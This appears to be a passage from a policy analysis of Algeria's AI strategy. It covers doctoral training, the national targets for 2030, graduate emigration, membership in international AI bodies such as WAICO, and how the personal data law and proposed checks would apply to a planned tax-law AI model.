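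Algeria already has doctoral schools for particular fields. Besides the one for AI and virtual teaching systems, the new schools Choukri listed for 2026-2027 cover medical biology, pharmaceutical sciences, mining resources, marine engineering, electric vehicles, and energy transition and renewables. El Khabar reported that the energy school's competition involves eight universities and was planned for November. L'Expression's *63 postes de doctorat à Djelfa* gives a figure of 63 places. If that is the total for all eight universities, places are spread thinly, with about eight students at each and perhaps one or two of them working on AI.

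The committee's plan includes both a national school and sector schools. It would make more sense to build the national school first, because six new sector schools would compete for the same few AI supervisors. The national school could teach all students together for the first year, then give each student a second supervisor from a hospital, a utility or a ministry. Existing schools, such as the one for energy, could supply many of those second supervisors. A sector could get its own AI school once it had, say, 20 students and enough people to supervise them.

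### Academic or company projects

A company can give a doctoral student data, a realistic problem and perhaps a job afterwards. The ministry wants public and private companies to help develop AI, including by supporting high-performance computing, according to Boutheldji (2026), in *نحو إطلاق مسابقة دكتوراه تضم 3 مدارس عليا في الإعلام الآلي*. The proposed joint fund could pay for some of this work.

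Company projects also go wrong in ways that academic ones usually don't. A manager who supported the project may leave partway through, or the company may decide the results are too sensitive to publish. Some firms also want doctoral students to deliver software within months, which is an engineer's job.

An agreement signed before the student starts can prevent most of this. It should let the student publish after a short review, perhaps 60 days, and keep using the data until the thesis is finished, even if the company withdraws. The supervisor should also keep a public dataset in reserve. Academic projects are still the better choice for subjects with no obvious customer, such as speech recognition for Tamazight or methods for testing legal answers.

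### The national research programme

The draft decree that the research network outlined in October would create a national AI research programme. In such programmes, researchers normally propose projects, experts rank them, and the winners receive funding for two or three years.

The network also planned a call for projects. L'Expression reports that it would open from November 2026, and Boutheldji puts the opening at the beginning of that month. It is unclear whether the call opened on time. According to the ministry's statement, the call belongs to the network, so it may not need to wait for the decree. If it doesn't wait, the money would have to come from an existing budget. The ministry has not announced a sum for either the call or the programme.

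The research programme could solve part of the supervision problem. If the network chose its projects before the schools held their competitive exam, students could join a team that already had a leader, data and money. Thirty-four projects with three students each would take all 102. This is difficult for the first intake because the schools may hold the exam before the programme has a decree. For the second intake, the network could require every large project to include at least one doctoral student.

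The experts should also look at what happens after the grant ends. Research like the 2025 projects on soils and leaf diseases can produce a good paper and then stop. A project would be more likely to become a service if, at the start, the agriculture ministry named the office that would use it.

### What the targets for 2030 count

Reports on Algerian AI give three very different training targets. ITWeb Africa attributes a goal of 30,000 AI engineers by 2030 to the government in general. In September 2026, Le Courrier d'Algérie's *ENSEIGNEMENT SUPERIEUR : 50 000 spécialistes en IA formés à l’horizon 2030* gave a target for higher education of 50,000 AI specialists. Middle East AI News links a target of 500,000 specialists in information and communications technology (ICT) to the country's digital transformation strategy, which the High Commission for Digitalisation runs.

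| Target | Probable owner | What it seems to count |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 AI engineers | The government; no ministry named | People with engineering degrees, if "engineer" has its usual Algerian meaning |
| 50,000 AI specialists | Higher education ministry | Probably master's graduates as well as engineers |
| 500,000 ICT specialists | High Commission for Digitalisation | Digital skills of all kinds, apparently including short courses |

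The 30,000 and 50,000 figures may be two versions of one target. The ministry could have raised the number over the summer, or widened the target from engineers to specialists. The wording matters because engineering diplomas and master's degrees are separate qualifications in Algeria, and ESTIN's entry rules list both.

The AI school alone cannot meet the engineering target if only engineers count. Five classes of 105, from 2026 to 2030, would produce 525 engineers, less than 2% of 30,000. If the target includes master's graduates, each of the 74 programmes would need to produce about 81 a year for five years, which is possible for a large university but seems high as an average. To reach 50,000 specialists, each programme would need to produce 135 a year.

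If a fifth of all 57,702 computing students finished each year, about 57,700 would graduate in five years. To reach 50,000, the ministry would have to count 87% of them as AI specialists. It could do this by adding an AI course to every computing degree. That might well be useful, but a programmer who has taken one AI course can't replace someone who trains models for a living.

The ICT target of 500,000 is almost nine times the number of computing students, so short courses have to supply most of the people needed. According to Algerian Radio, one such course, a vocational AI programme, began in April and consists of eight weeks of intensive training and four weeks of project work. Its teachers began training in January. Middle East AI News describes the programme as part of the strategy that includes the ICT target, which suggests that people who complete the 12 weeks will count towards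 it.

The target of training 500,000 people in five years is hard to reach. A classroom that ran the programme four times a year, with 25 students each time, would train 100 people a year, so meeting the target would take 1,000 classrooms.

These targets would be more useful if each came with a definition, a starting date and a yearly count. The 102 doctoral places hardly affect any of them directly and would contribute mainly by producing teachers. If the 46 researchers in the middle case each taught 60 students a year, they would reach 2,760 students a year, though only from the early 2030s.

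### Emigration and jobs

Middle East AI News calls keeping this talent in the country the critical challenge. It gives no emigration rate, and good figures for Algerian AI graduates do not seem to exist.

*Principales évolutions en matière d'éducation, de compétences et d'emploi* (Folisi, 2026), a country report for the EU's European Training Foundation, gives the share of Algerians living abroad as 3.8%, based on United Nations population data for 2024. This figure could easily be misused, because it compares all Algerian emigrants, whatever their age or education and however long ago they left, with the country's whole population. The rate for recent AI graduates could be many times higher.

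The ministry knows the names of the 105 engineers who graduated in June, and one person could telephone all of them in a week to find out what they are doing. A yearly table showing how many graduates were working in Algeria, studying there, living abroad or looking for a job would be better evidence than anything now available. After three years it would also show whether the reserved doctoral places had persuaded people to stay.

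Folisi found that Algerians with medium-level qualifications have the highest employment rate, while higher-education graduates do poorly. Women have low employment at every level of education. These results cover all subjects, so computing graduates may do much better than average. Folisi also found gaps in employability data, though that part of the report concerns vocational training.

The reason graduates leave affects what the committee should do. Better salaries and equipment might keep some of them if they go because foreign employers pay more for work they could also do at home. But if they go because few Algerian employers need AI specialists, training more PhDs will mostly increase the number who leave. Both reasons probably apply to some extent, and the committee could survey graduates to find out.

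The higher education and labour ministries are developing a national framework that links degrees to the skills employers need, according to Fassi. The higher education ministry is using it to revise courses, starting with the humanities and social sciences and then economics and management. Choukri counted 134 university incubators and 78 "AI houses" for graduates who want to start a company. He said these and other support centres had helped create more than 500 spin-off companies and register over 300 patents. He did not say how many of the companies work on AI or still have customers.

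To reach people who have already left, the government is relying on the Supreme Council for the National Scientific Community Abroad, which the cabinet approved in June. Choukri said the council would involve Algerian scientists abroad in policy and help them share technology and support laboratories and start-ups. This is realistic, because a professor with a career in Paris or Montreal is much more likely to co-supervise a thesis than to move back. The vocational AI programme has already used diaspora experts to design its courses.

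None of these measures guarantees a job to a new PhD graduate. The ministry could add such a guarantee by creating research and teaching posts in the years when the 102 students are due to finish, and telling the students about these posts when they start. Employing all 46 researchers in the middle case would cost about $1.4 million a year, at the $30,000 a year each assumed for engineers in the computing cluster example.

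## International cooperation on AI

The committee for international cooperation on AI applications had less to report in October than any of the other four. According to the ministry's statement in L'Expression, the committee was still coordinating with the foreign ministry so that Algeria could benefit from international AI initiatives. The statement did not mention a specific initiative, partner country or project.

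The foreign ministry has to take part because it handles treaties and most agreements between governments. But its diplomats depend on the other committees to know how many accelerators Algerian researchers need and which datasets they may share. Those committees were still working this out, so the international cooperation committee may not have had much to ask for yet.

### The organisation in Shanghai

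The largest new initiative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the Chinese government proposed in July 2025, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Benmouloud, the head of the High Commission for Digitalisation, signed on President Tebboune's behalf, with Algeria as a founding member, according to Algerian Radio's *Benmouloud Signs the Agreement Establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Organization in Shanghai* (2026). Algerian officials usually leave "Cooperation" out of the organization's name.

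The World AI Cooperation Organization's first 29 members were China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve other Asian countries, according to the breakdown in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam, Togo and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 members. The United States and the members of the European Union did not join.

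The organisation's stated purpose is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair for all humanity, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Its functions are more useful for judging what Algeria might get. According to an analysis of the agreement by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, the organisation is to run a platform that matches what some members need with what others can supply. It is also to train people, encourage joint work on open-source AI, and bring members' strategies, rules and technical standards closer together. These functions cover only civilian AI.

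The matching platform could help the Algerian committees. If the agriculture ministry needed labelled pictures of diseased date palms, for example, another member that grows the same crop might already have them. But someone in Algeria would have to write the request in enough detail for a foreign laboratory to answer it.

### What founding membership commits Algeria to

For now, membership commits Algeria to very little, because a country that has signed a treaty but not ratified it generally only has to avoid undermining it. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily. On 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China had been the first to ratify, Xinhua reported, so Algeria had not ratified before China. In Algeria the president ratifies treaties, but parliament must first approve those that create spending outside the state budget. This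 might apply here because members pay yearly contributions.

Magliveras explains that the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. A council of all members then makes the decisions, and a secretariat carries them out. The council will set each country's contribution on a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency. It may also consider how developed a country is. A member can leave with at least a year's notice but still has to pay what it owes. Magliveras describes no duty to buy a member's technology or to hand over data.

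The council decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise, a decision needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 countries ratified, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes, less than half the membership, could carry a decision. With only three members, any two could decide.

Algeria has a reason to ratify early, because the first members will write the rules of procedure and the financial rules and decide which outside donations to accept. Waiting would let the government see the size of its contribution before agreeing to pay it. Since leaving is fairly easy, early ratification seems the better choice if Algeria has a particular rule or project in mind, but otherwise it would mostly be paying for membership.

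In November, the Chinese spokesman was still talking about making the organisation operational. The committee is therefore unlikely to get anything from it before February 2027, when the tax-law model is due.

### What China has offered

At the Shanghai conference, China promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China also promised international centres for cooperation on AI applications over the same period, according to a longer extract from the announcement published by the Chinese Consulate General in Chicago (2026).

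The number of places is small for any one country. If China divided them evenly among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, Algeria would get about 37, or seven a year. If China divided them only among the other 37 founding members of WAICO, Algeria would get about 135. Seven places a year could still be valuable if they went to the engineers who will run a national computing centre, but much less so if they went to officials who spent a week listening to speeches.

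China made the offer to developing countries in general, so Algeria may not need to be a member to take it up. Membership is also not required to use open-weight Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download. Membership adds a vote, access to the matching platform and perhaps some goodwill when China chooses where to put its centres.

Open models also need hardware to run on. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2,800 gigabytes. Storing them would take 20 accelerators with 141 gigabytes of memory each, spread across three of the eight servers in the illustrative cluster costed earlier, and running the model would take more memory. The committee would benefit more from a partner that helped it adapt a smaller model than from one that gave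 it a very large one.

### The African AI Council and other African projects

Algeria took part in the operational launch of the African AI Council in early July 2026, according to Le Courrier d'Algérie's *INTELLIGENCE ARTIFICIELLE* (2026). This is probably the council that Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments for digital development, announced in Kigali in April 2025.

It is unclear what the council can deliver, because "operational" may mean that it has staff and money or only that its members have begun to meet. A council without staff or money could help governments agree on common rules or negotiate jointly with a cloud company for lower prices, but it could not provide computing time to Algerian doctoral students.

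On 1 December, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched the AI Leaders Collective to turn Africa's AI priorities into results, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026).

ATLAS Umoja AI is closer to what the Algerian committees need. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, launched this language-model initiative in July with the governments of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo (Whitehead, 2026, *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI*). Algeria was not among them. The initiative is meant to extend an approach that Nigeria had already used for its own model.

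Algeria could propose something similar for Tamazight, whose varieties are also spoken in Morocco, Libya, Mali and Niger. Political tensions would make this harder, since Algeria broke off diplomatic relations with Morocco in 2021 and much of the recent work on Tamazight data is Moroccan. But researchers can use openly published recordings without an agreement between the two governments. The committee could pay Algerian universities to record Kabyle and other Algerian varieties and publish the recordings in the same format as the Moroccan ones, so that researchers in both countries can combine them.

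### European and Gulf partners

Cooperation with Europe happens more through companies than through ministries. In June 2026, African AI innovators signed seven partnerships with Italian and European industry leaders in Bologna, according to Whitehead's *Seven African-European AI Partnerships Signed in Bologna* (2026). They signed them under the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which the G7 has endorsed. Algeria is part of the Mattei Plan, Italy's programme of partnerships with Africa, so its start-ups have a reasonable case for joining a later round.

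The partnerships were signed at a technology park that also houses Leonardo, one of Europe's large public supercomputers. With a few thousand hours on a machine like that, an Algerian team could train models before its own centre opens, though Algeria's hosting rules would mostly limit the team to public data.

Algeria's best link with the Gulf may be Debbah, a professor who chairs the AI Council and works in Abu Dhabi, where developers built the Jais models for Arabic. He could probably arrange a technical exchange faster than two foreign ministries could negotiate an agreement, but the exchange would depend on him and would end if he changed jobs.

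The higher education ministry did not mention any bilateral agreement when it described the committee's work in October. Morocco's work with Mistral is a useful comparison for any agreement that names AI, because it involves a named company and two named products. A memorandum that only promises to "strengthen cooperation in AI" would not give the committee a specific result to check a year later.

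The committee could put these questions to possible partners:

| Source of help | Who would deliver it | Timing | What to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | A secretariat in Shanghai, with money from members and approved donors | After three ratifications | Who chooses the projects, and who owns the results? |
| China's training places | The Chinese government | Over five years from July 2026 | Do the courses teach skills that work on any chip, or one supplier's system? |
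| China's application centres | The Chinese government, probably with host countries | Over five years from July 2026 | Where will the data be stored, and who can copy it? |
| African AI Council | Unclear | Launched in July 2026 | Does it have a budget, or does it only advise? |
| AI Hub for Sustainable Development | Italian and European companies | First seven partnerships signed in June 2026 | Can an Algerian team take its trained model home and keep using it? |

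### Cooperation and sovereign AI

Algeria wants both foreign help with AI and AI that no foreign supplier can switch off, and its ministers consider these goals compatible.

*Baddari Calls for Effective AI Governance* (Saada, 2026) summarises the view Baddari set out in the newspaper Le Soir d'Algérie in July. He argued that power now depends on mastering data, digital infrastructure and algorithms, as the strength of empires once depended on control of the seas, and that countries therefore have to protect themselves against "technological predation". He called for effective governance to prevent misuse of AI, and presented Algeria's tradition of non-alignment as a source of stability while the great powers compete over technology.

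In a statement from Shanghai that allAfrica carried, Benmouloud called for equal opportunities, respect for the sovereignty of states and more cooperation among developing countries. She also wanted AI to reflect the world's cultures and languages, and offered Algeria as a gateway between Africa and the Mediterranean. She said Algeria was ready to pass a digital law that would establish the principles of open data and open-source software.

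Open models do much to reconcile the two positions, because a country can keep running a model even after a dispute with the state where it was developed. Quartz (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping used the Shanghai conference to present China as the leading advocate of open-source AI and an alternative to Washington's approach. Access to American technology also depends on politics. The United States relaxed its limits on AI chips for the United Arab Emirates after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. A non-aligned country has good reason not to rely on access that depends on such support.

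Critics can point to the Shanghai project's dependence on China. Magliveras describes WAICO as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out alone, and he thinks its future will be in doubt if few countries ratify. He also mentions a suggestion that China will use the organisation to influence debates at the UN. DigiChina's *Forum*, a specialist discussion hosted by Stanford University, treats the conference as a crucial chance for Beijing to promote its model of AI development.

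Huawei also used the conference to promote its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a large AI computing system, Fortune (2026) reported. WAICO can accept money from companies if its council approves, so a supplier could one day pay for training on its own machines. Algeria could then come to depend on that supplier without anyone forcing it to. Engineers would learn the company's software on a free course and write their programs for it, and three years later the cheapest option would be to buy more of the same equipment.

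A second criticism is that Algeria signs declarations without starting projects. Between July and October, the government signed the Shanghai agreement, joined the launch of the African council and set up a committee for international cooperation, but it had no joint project to announce. However, three months is a short time in diplomacy, and staying with the UN would not clearly have produced more. Magliveras harshly criticises the UN's debates on AI, which he thinks cannot lead to binding rules.

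The lack of projects is a bigger problem than dependence, because Algeria has not yet received anything from these initiatives that it could become dependent on. Dependence will matter once a partner offers a large amount of equipment, and the committee can prepare now by deciding which conditions to insist on.

If a foreign company offers servers and engineers for a project on crop diseases, Algerian staff should hold the administrator passwords and decide when the company can connect remotely. The farmers' records should stay on machines in Algeria. The contract should cover spare parts for the life of the servers and give Algeria the trained weights, the code and the right to change both. Before the last payment, the Algerian team should run the finished model once on another manufacturer's chips. If the model does not run on them, Algeria will have to keep buying from that company or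 pay to rewrite the software.

The first project could be less ambitious. The committee could ask one partner for ten places on a three-month course in running accelerator clusters, and choose the engineers before the equipment arrives. That would cost little and give the committee a partner, a date and a result to report at a later multisectoral meeting.

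## Rules and checks on AI in public services

None of the five committees deals with law, ethics or safety, although the August roadmap included safeguards, according to ITWeb Africa. Algeria has a fairly detailed personal data law and an authority to enforce it, but no known rule requires anyone to check whether a government AI system gives correct answers.

### Who could write the missing rules

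The National Authority for the Protection of Personal Data has the strongest claim to the task. Article 25 of the personal data law, *Loi n° 18-07 du 25 Ramadhan 1439 correspondant au 10 juin 2018* (2018), lets it write standards and rules of conduct and ethics for using personal data. It can also advise organisations testing new systems and order them to change or destroy data.

A sixth committee would have none of these powers and would report to Baddari, whose own ministry leads the work. These are good reasons to leave the rules to a body outside the committees.

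The authority's remit covers only personal data, though. A model that contains only published tax law and stores nothing about its users would fall outside it, even if it gave thousands of people the wrong rate. The AI Council has the expertise to set accuracy standards but no known power to enforce them. The High Commission's new software agency will develop AI systems itself, so it would have the same conflict of interest as the committees.

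The simplest solution would be to split the work. The data authority could handle personal data, the AI Council could write a short list of minimum tests, and the minister whose department uses a system could sign a statement that it has passed them. The multisectoral meeting could then refuse to count a project as delivered until the minister had signed.

### No AI law yet

In April 2026, AlgeriaTech News called the lack of a draft AI law the strategy's most significant credibility gap. It said the strategy's credibility would depend partly on whether the government presented and passed such a law within 12 to 18 months, or by October 2027 at the latest. No public bill seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

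That judgement is a little harsh, because the site describes the data protection rules as of 2018 and leaves out an important 2025 amendment. The digital law that Benmouloud mentioned in Shanghai might also help, but the principles she named were open data and open-source software, not the testing of AI.

Without waiting for either law, the tax directorate could issue an instruction on who may use the tax-law model, who corrects it and what happens to a taxpayer who follows a wrong answer. An AI law would be more useful for rights that apply to every ministry, and for penalties, which an internal instruction cannot create.

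### The personal data law

Parliament passed Law 18-07, the data protection law, in 2018, but it applied only from August 2023 because it depended on an authority that did not yet exist. The president appointed the authority's members in May 2022, according to CMS. Law 25-11 amended Law 18-07 on 24 July 2025 and took effect the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law no. 25-11 on data protection, including data protection authority governance*.

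Personal data means any information about a person whom someone could identify, directly or indirectly. A tax number is enough. These provisions matter most for AI in government:

- Consent. People normally have to agree to the use of their data, but an administration does not need consent for a legal obligation or a task of public authority. Collecting taxes is clearly such a task.
- Purpose. An administration must state why it collects data and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. It may keep only what it needs, for as long as it needs it.
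- Declaration. It must declare the processing to the authority beforehand. It can start once it has a receipt, which the authority must send within 48 hours. The authority then has ten days from the declaration to decide that the project is risky enough to need a full authorisation.
- Linking files. The authorisation that public bodies need before they connect files would cover, for example, tax returns and health insurance records.
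- Automated decisions. No one may take a decision with legal effects for a person solely on the basis of automated processing that profiles the person or assesses aspects of their personality. There are exceptions for contracts and for decisions that grant a person's request.

The 2025 amendment brought Algeria's data protection rules closer to the European Union's, with more emphasis on accountability and risk, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Algeria*. Organisations now have to appoint a data protection officer and keep a register of how they use personal data. They also need an automatic logbook that records each operation, its reason and date and, where possible, who carried it out (Foughali, *Recent Developments in the Protection of Personal Data under Law 25/11*, 2026).

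Lawyers disagree about the scope of one of the most useful additions, the impact assessment, in which an organisation works out how a system could harm people's rights before using it. CMS treats the assessment as a duty for any high-risk use of personal data. Foughali, a law researcher at the University of Sétif 2, ties it to criminal justice and adds that it matters most for systems that use AI or process data on a large scale.

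Foughali's reading fits the structure of the law better, because the assessment is in Article 45 bis 6, just after articles about suspects, victims and limits on rights during investigations. The scope of the duty to report a data breach within five days is similarly uncertain. If Foughali is right, the tax directorate could launch an ordinary tax assistant without meeting either obligation, although it would be wise to meet both.

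### How strong the authority is

The data authority can inspect the places where an organisation processes data, and nobody can refuse it information on grounds of professional secrecy. It can issue a warning or a formal notice, impose a fine, and withdraw the receipt or authorisation that makes the processing lawful. Organisations can appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court.

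The fine for refusing people their rights is 500,000 dinars, or about €3,300 at the exchange rate CMS uses, which is unlikely to deter a ministry. Withdrawing the receipt is a much stronger threat, because the ministry would have to stop using the data for up to a year, or permanently. Some breaches of the law are also crimes, punishable by two months to five years in prison.

Under the 2018 text, the authority has 16 members. Seven represent ministries, including defence, interior and justice, and the president chooses three more, including the chair. The others are three senior judges, two members of parliament and a representative of the National Human Rights Council. The finance and higher education ministries have no seat, so neither would judge its own tax-law model. But ten of the 16 members represent ministries or are chosen by the president, which makes it harder to believe the authority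 would stop a project the government badly wanted. The first members' five-year terms end in May 2027, three months after the model is due.

The authority has been fully operational since August 2023 and has published its first decisions, according to the law firm Gide. It may be slow, though. By law it must decide on an authorisation within two months, or four if it extends the deadline, and no reply counts as a refusal. Foughali cites an approval for a transfer of data abroad that is dated 12 November 2025 but has a file number from 2024. If the number gives the year of the application, the decision took more than ten months.

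### Tax secrecy and cybersecurity

The Code of Tax Procedures requires professional secrecy from people who assess or collect taxes or handle tax disputes. A university engineer who helps build an AI system may not fit that description. Article 40 of the personal data law closes most of this gap by binding anyone who learns personal data through their work to secrecy, even after they leave the job. An outside company that runs the servers also needs a contract that allows it to act only on the administration's instructions.

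A national council sets the cybersecurity strategy and a national agency coordinates it. Both sit above the security units inside public institutions. A national response team at CERIST, a research centre in Algiers, collects and analyses reports of attacks.

CMS found no general deadline for reporting a cyberattack outside the rules on personal data. If an intruder changed a tax rate in the legal assistant's collection of laws, the model would give the wrong rate to everyone who asked, but no personal data would leak, so the tax directorate might have no legal deadline for telling anyone. The tax-law project should set its own reporting deadline, since users could keep relying on the false rate for weeks.

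### Applying the rules to the tax-law model

The committee first has to decide whether the model will use taxpayers' files or only published law. The ministry's statement in L'Expression describes a model for tax legislation, so the model probably needs only published texts. Training it on these texts raises few privacy problems.

The questions people ask are more sensitive than the texts. If a shopkeeper types in his tax number and asks how to declare money he has hidden since 2022, and the system stores the question, the tax administration has something close to a confession. The purpose rule should prevent an inspector from using it to start an ordinary audit, but criminal investigators work under separate provisions. People who think a question could lead to an investigation will avoid the voluntary settlement, or at least avoid asking about it.

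The directorate can prevent this by offering the public version without a login, removing tax numbers automatically and deleting questions after perhaps 30 days. It should also promise in writing not to use the questions for audits. If it stores any questions that could identify a person, it has to declare this to the data authority and tell users beforehand what it keeps and why.

A later version of the assistant could use taxpayers' own files, such as a company's returns, to identify which payment was late as well as explain the general rule. More of this data is now digital because all taxpayers have been able to pay online since 25 July 2026, Musa reported. But connecting the returns to another administration's files could require an authorisation. Even if the authority kept to the legal limit of four months, the wait could last as long as the whole tax-law project.

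If the directorate limits this version to officials, each should see only the files they already handle, and the logbook should record every search. Otherwise a clerk could use the tool to look up a neighbour.

#### When an official should confirm an answer

No official needs to approve general information, such as the deadline for a return. Requiring approval for every answer would remove most of the benefit. An official should confirm an answer before the administration uses it to set an amount, refuse a request or impose a penalty.

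Officials have to actually check the system's answer before confirming it. An official with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is barely enough to open the file. Managers can test the review by adding a few deliberately wrong answers each week. If officials approve most of them, the system is in effect deciding alone, and the signature only makes it look as if a person judged the case.

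#### Who pays for a wrong answer

No public rule for the model covers this. A taxpayer would probably have to pay the correct tax whatever rate the assistant gave, because the law sets the rate. If the 2027 finance law raised the rate of the voluntary settlement to 12% but the model still gave 8%, someone who declared 10 million dinars would pay 800,000 and owe another 400,000.

It would be fair to collect the missing 400,000 dinars but waive any penalty or late charge. The taxpayer would need proof, so the assistant should provide a dated copy of each answer with a reference number. The directorate might object that people could ask misleading questions to get a useful answer. It could deal with this by protecting only those who described their situation honestly.

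In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a fare. An airline can afford to honour a mistaken price, but a tax office that honoured a mistaken tax rate would be charging people different rates under the same law.

Some taxpayers can already get more certainty through the *rescrit fiscal*, a procedure in which the tax administration gives a binding written opinion on a particular case. The assistant should direct people to it when a lot of money depends on the answer.

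#### How to appeal

A taxpayer cannot really appeal against an explanation, but if it leads to a wrong tax bill, they would usually complain to the tax administration and then, if necessary, go to an administrative court. The taxpayer should attach the saved answer to the complaint.

If personal data contains an error, the administration has ten days to correct it free of charge. If it refuses or does not reply, the person can go to the data authority, which must assign one of its members to investigate. People can also ask a court for compensation, including for non-financial harm, according to CMS.

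These routes work only if people know that AI played a part in a decision. The tax office should therefore say so in its letters and name an official who can explain the decision without referring to the software.

### Explaining the law or choosing whom to audit

A tool that selects people for audits does much more harm when it fails than one that explains the law, because the people it selects may never learn why. Users of the legal tool can read the article it cites and disagree with its answer.

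| | Explains published tax law | Answers about a taxpayer's own file | Selects taxpayers for audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Whatever users type | One person's returns, payments and debts | Many people's returns, perhaps linked to other files |
| Before launch | A declaration if questions could identify users | A declaration and strict limits on access | Probably an authorisation if it links files; an impact assessment in any case |
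| Human role | Testing and corrections | An official confirms amounts | An official decides on each audit and records the reasons |
| Typical harm | A wrong rate or deadline | A wrong balance, or a leak of someone else's data | An unjustified audit |

Errors in audit selection are also more common than one would expect from the accuracy figures, because serious fraud is fairly rare. If 2,000 of 100,000 taxpayers commit serious fraud, a system that catches 80% of them finds 1,600. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 98,000, it adds 4,900 people to the list, so about three quarters of the 6,500 people flagged have not committed serious fraud.

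It is unclear whether the ban on purely automated decisions covers this kind of list. The administration could argue that opening an audit is only a preliminary step, and that an inspector makes the decision that counts. A taxpayer could reply that an audit brings legal duties, such as handing over accounts. If the audit is part of a criminal investigation, the 2025 rules remove the person's right to object and let investigators delay or refuse access to the data. Yet an impact assessment is also most clearly compulsory in these cases.

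Amsterdam's experience shows how hard it is to make such a system fair. The city built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate, and left nationality, gender and age out of its data. A 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw found that the first version still wrongly flagged migrants more often. The developers corrected this, but when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. It was also no better than the caseworkers, so the city dropped it.

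Algeria has not announced that the tax-law model will select people for audit. Legal assistance and audit selection could become connected later, because the same servers and engineers could support both. The personal data law offers some protection, since an administration must tell the authority without delay if it changes the declared purpose. The tax directorate could add more protection by keeping the legal assistant on a system with no connection to taxpayers' files.

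### Checks a ministry could require

Britain's trials of GOV.UK Chat, an assistant for the government's official website, are a useful model for introducing a tool that explains rules. The Government Digital Service tested the assistant on a limited group and published the results in January 2024. Nearly 70% of survey respondents found the replies useful, but the team said accuracy was not yet high enough for a government site. The team then ran another limited trial, with businesses, instead of opening the tool to everyone.

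That is worth copying because the team published a disappointing result and acted on it. An Algerian ministry could put similar conditions in writing before it accepts a system:

1. Published test results. The ministry publishes the number of questions, the error rate, the worst mistakes and the pass mark, which it sets before the test. It publishes new results after every finance law.
2. Logs. The system records its version, the passages it retrieved and its answer. Engineers can then find out why it made a mistake, and they usually don't need the user's name for that.
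3. Incident reports. Anyone can report an error through a simple form. If the model has given a wrong rate or deadline, the ministry publishes a correction within, say, five working days and says how many answers may be wrong.
4. Outside review. People who did not build the system test it before launch and once a year afterwards. They could come from a university outside the project, together with a tax lawyer and an accountant who works with small firms.

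The ministry should also name one official who can switch the system off without waiting for a meeting. This would be most useful in January, when a new finance law takes effect.

Some developers will object that these checks would take up much of a four-month project. A small group of officials could test the model without most of the checks, because each official could be warned individually about an error. All the checks should apply before the public gets access. For an audit system, the reviewers should also compare error rates between regions, types of business and sizes of firm. They should be able to recommend stopping the project, as Amsterdam did.

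### Concerns about state use of data

The available criticism from inside Algeria comes mostly from legal researchers. Foughali welcomes the 2025 amendment as an improvement but sees several weaknesses. The law does not make clear how data protection officers are appointed or how independent they are from the organisation they monitor, so the role could become a formality. The regional offices meant to carry out inspections still need implementing rules. Foughali also wants more qualified staff and equipment for the authority, and clearer limits on how much personal data investigators may collect.

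An Algerian paper on the authority's legal status, whose abstract appears on Thèses-Algérie, concludes that the law's attractive wording on independence will face a real challenge in practice.

The political setting makes these weaknesses more serious. Algerian authorities have arrested hundreds of people for activism and statements on social media, according to BTI, the Bertelsmann Stiftung's index of political and economic change. BTI counted more than 288 political prisoners and found that the government had revised anti-terrorism laws to target dissent. These findings extend only to about early 2023 and are not about AI.

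Algeria's 2018 data protection law does not apply to data that the state collects for defence and national security. The more broadly the authorities define a security threat, the more data is exempt. A ministry could build an AI system for a harmless purpose and later receive a request for its records on security grounds. The best protection is to avoid storing questions that can be traced to the people who asked them.

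BTI also reports that many associations complain of official interference. This may be one reason no Algerian rights group seems to have published a position on the tax-law model, though the project is also very new.

President Tebboune has denied that Algeria imprisons people for their opinions. Officials have expressed general support for privacy and the ethical use of AI, but none seems to have answered the researchers' more specific points about independence and missing rules.

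The tax directorate could answer some of these questions for its own project by publishing its declaration to the data authority. If the model stores personal data, the declaration already has to give the purpose, how long the directorate will keep the data and who will receive it, so publishing it would take almost no extra work.
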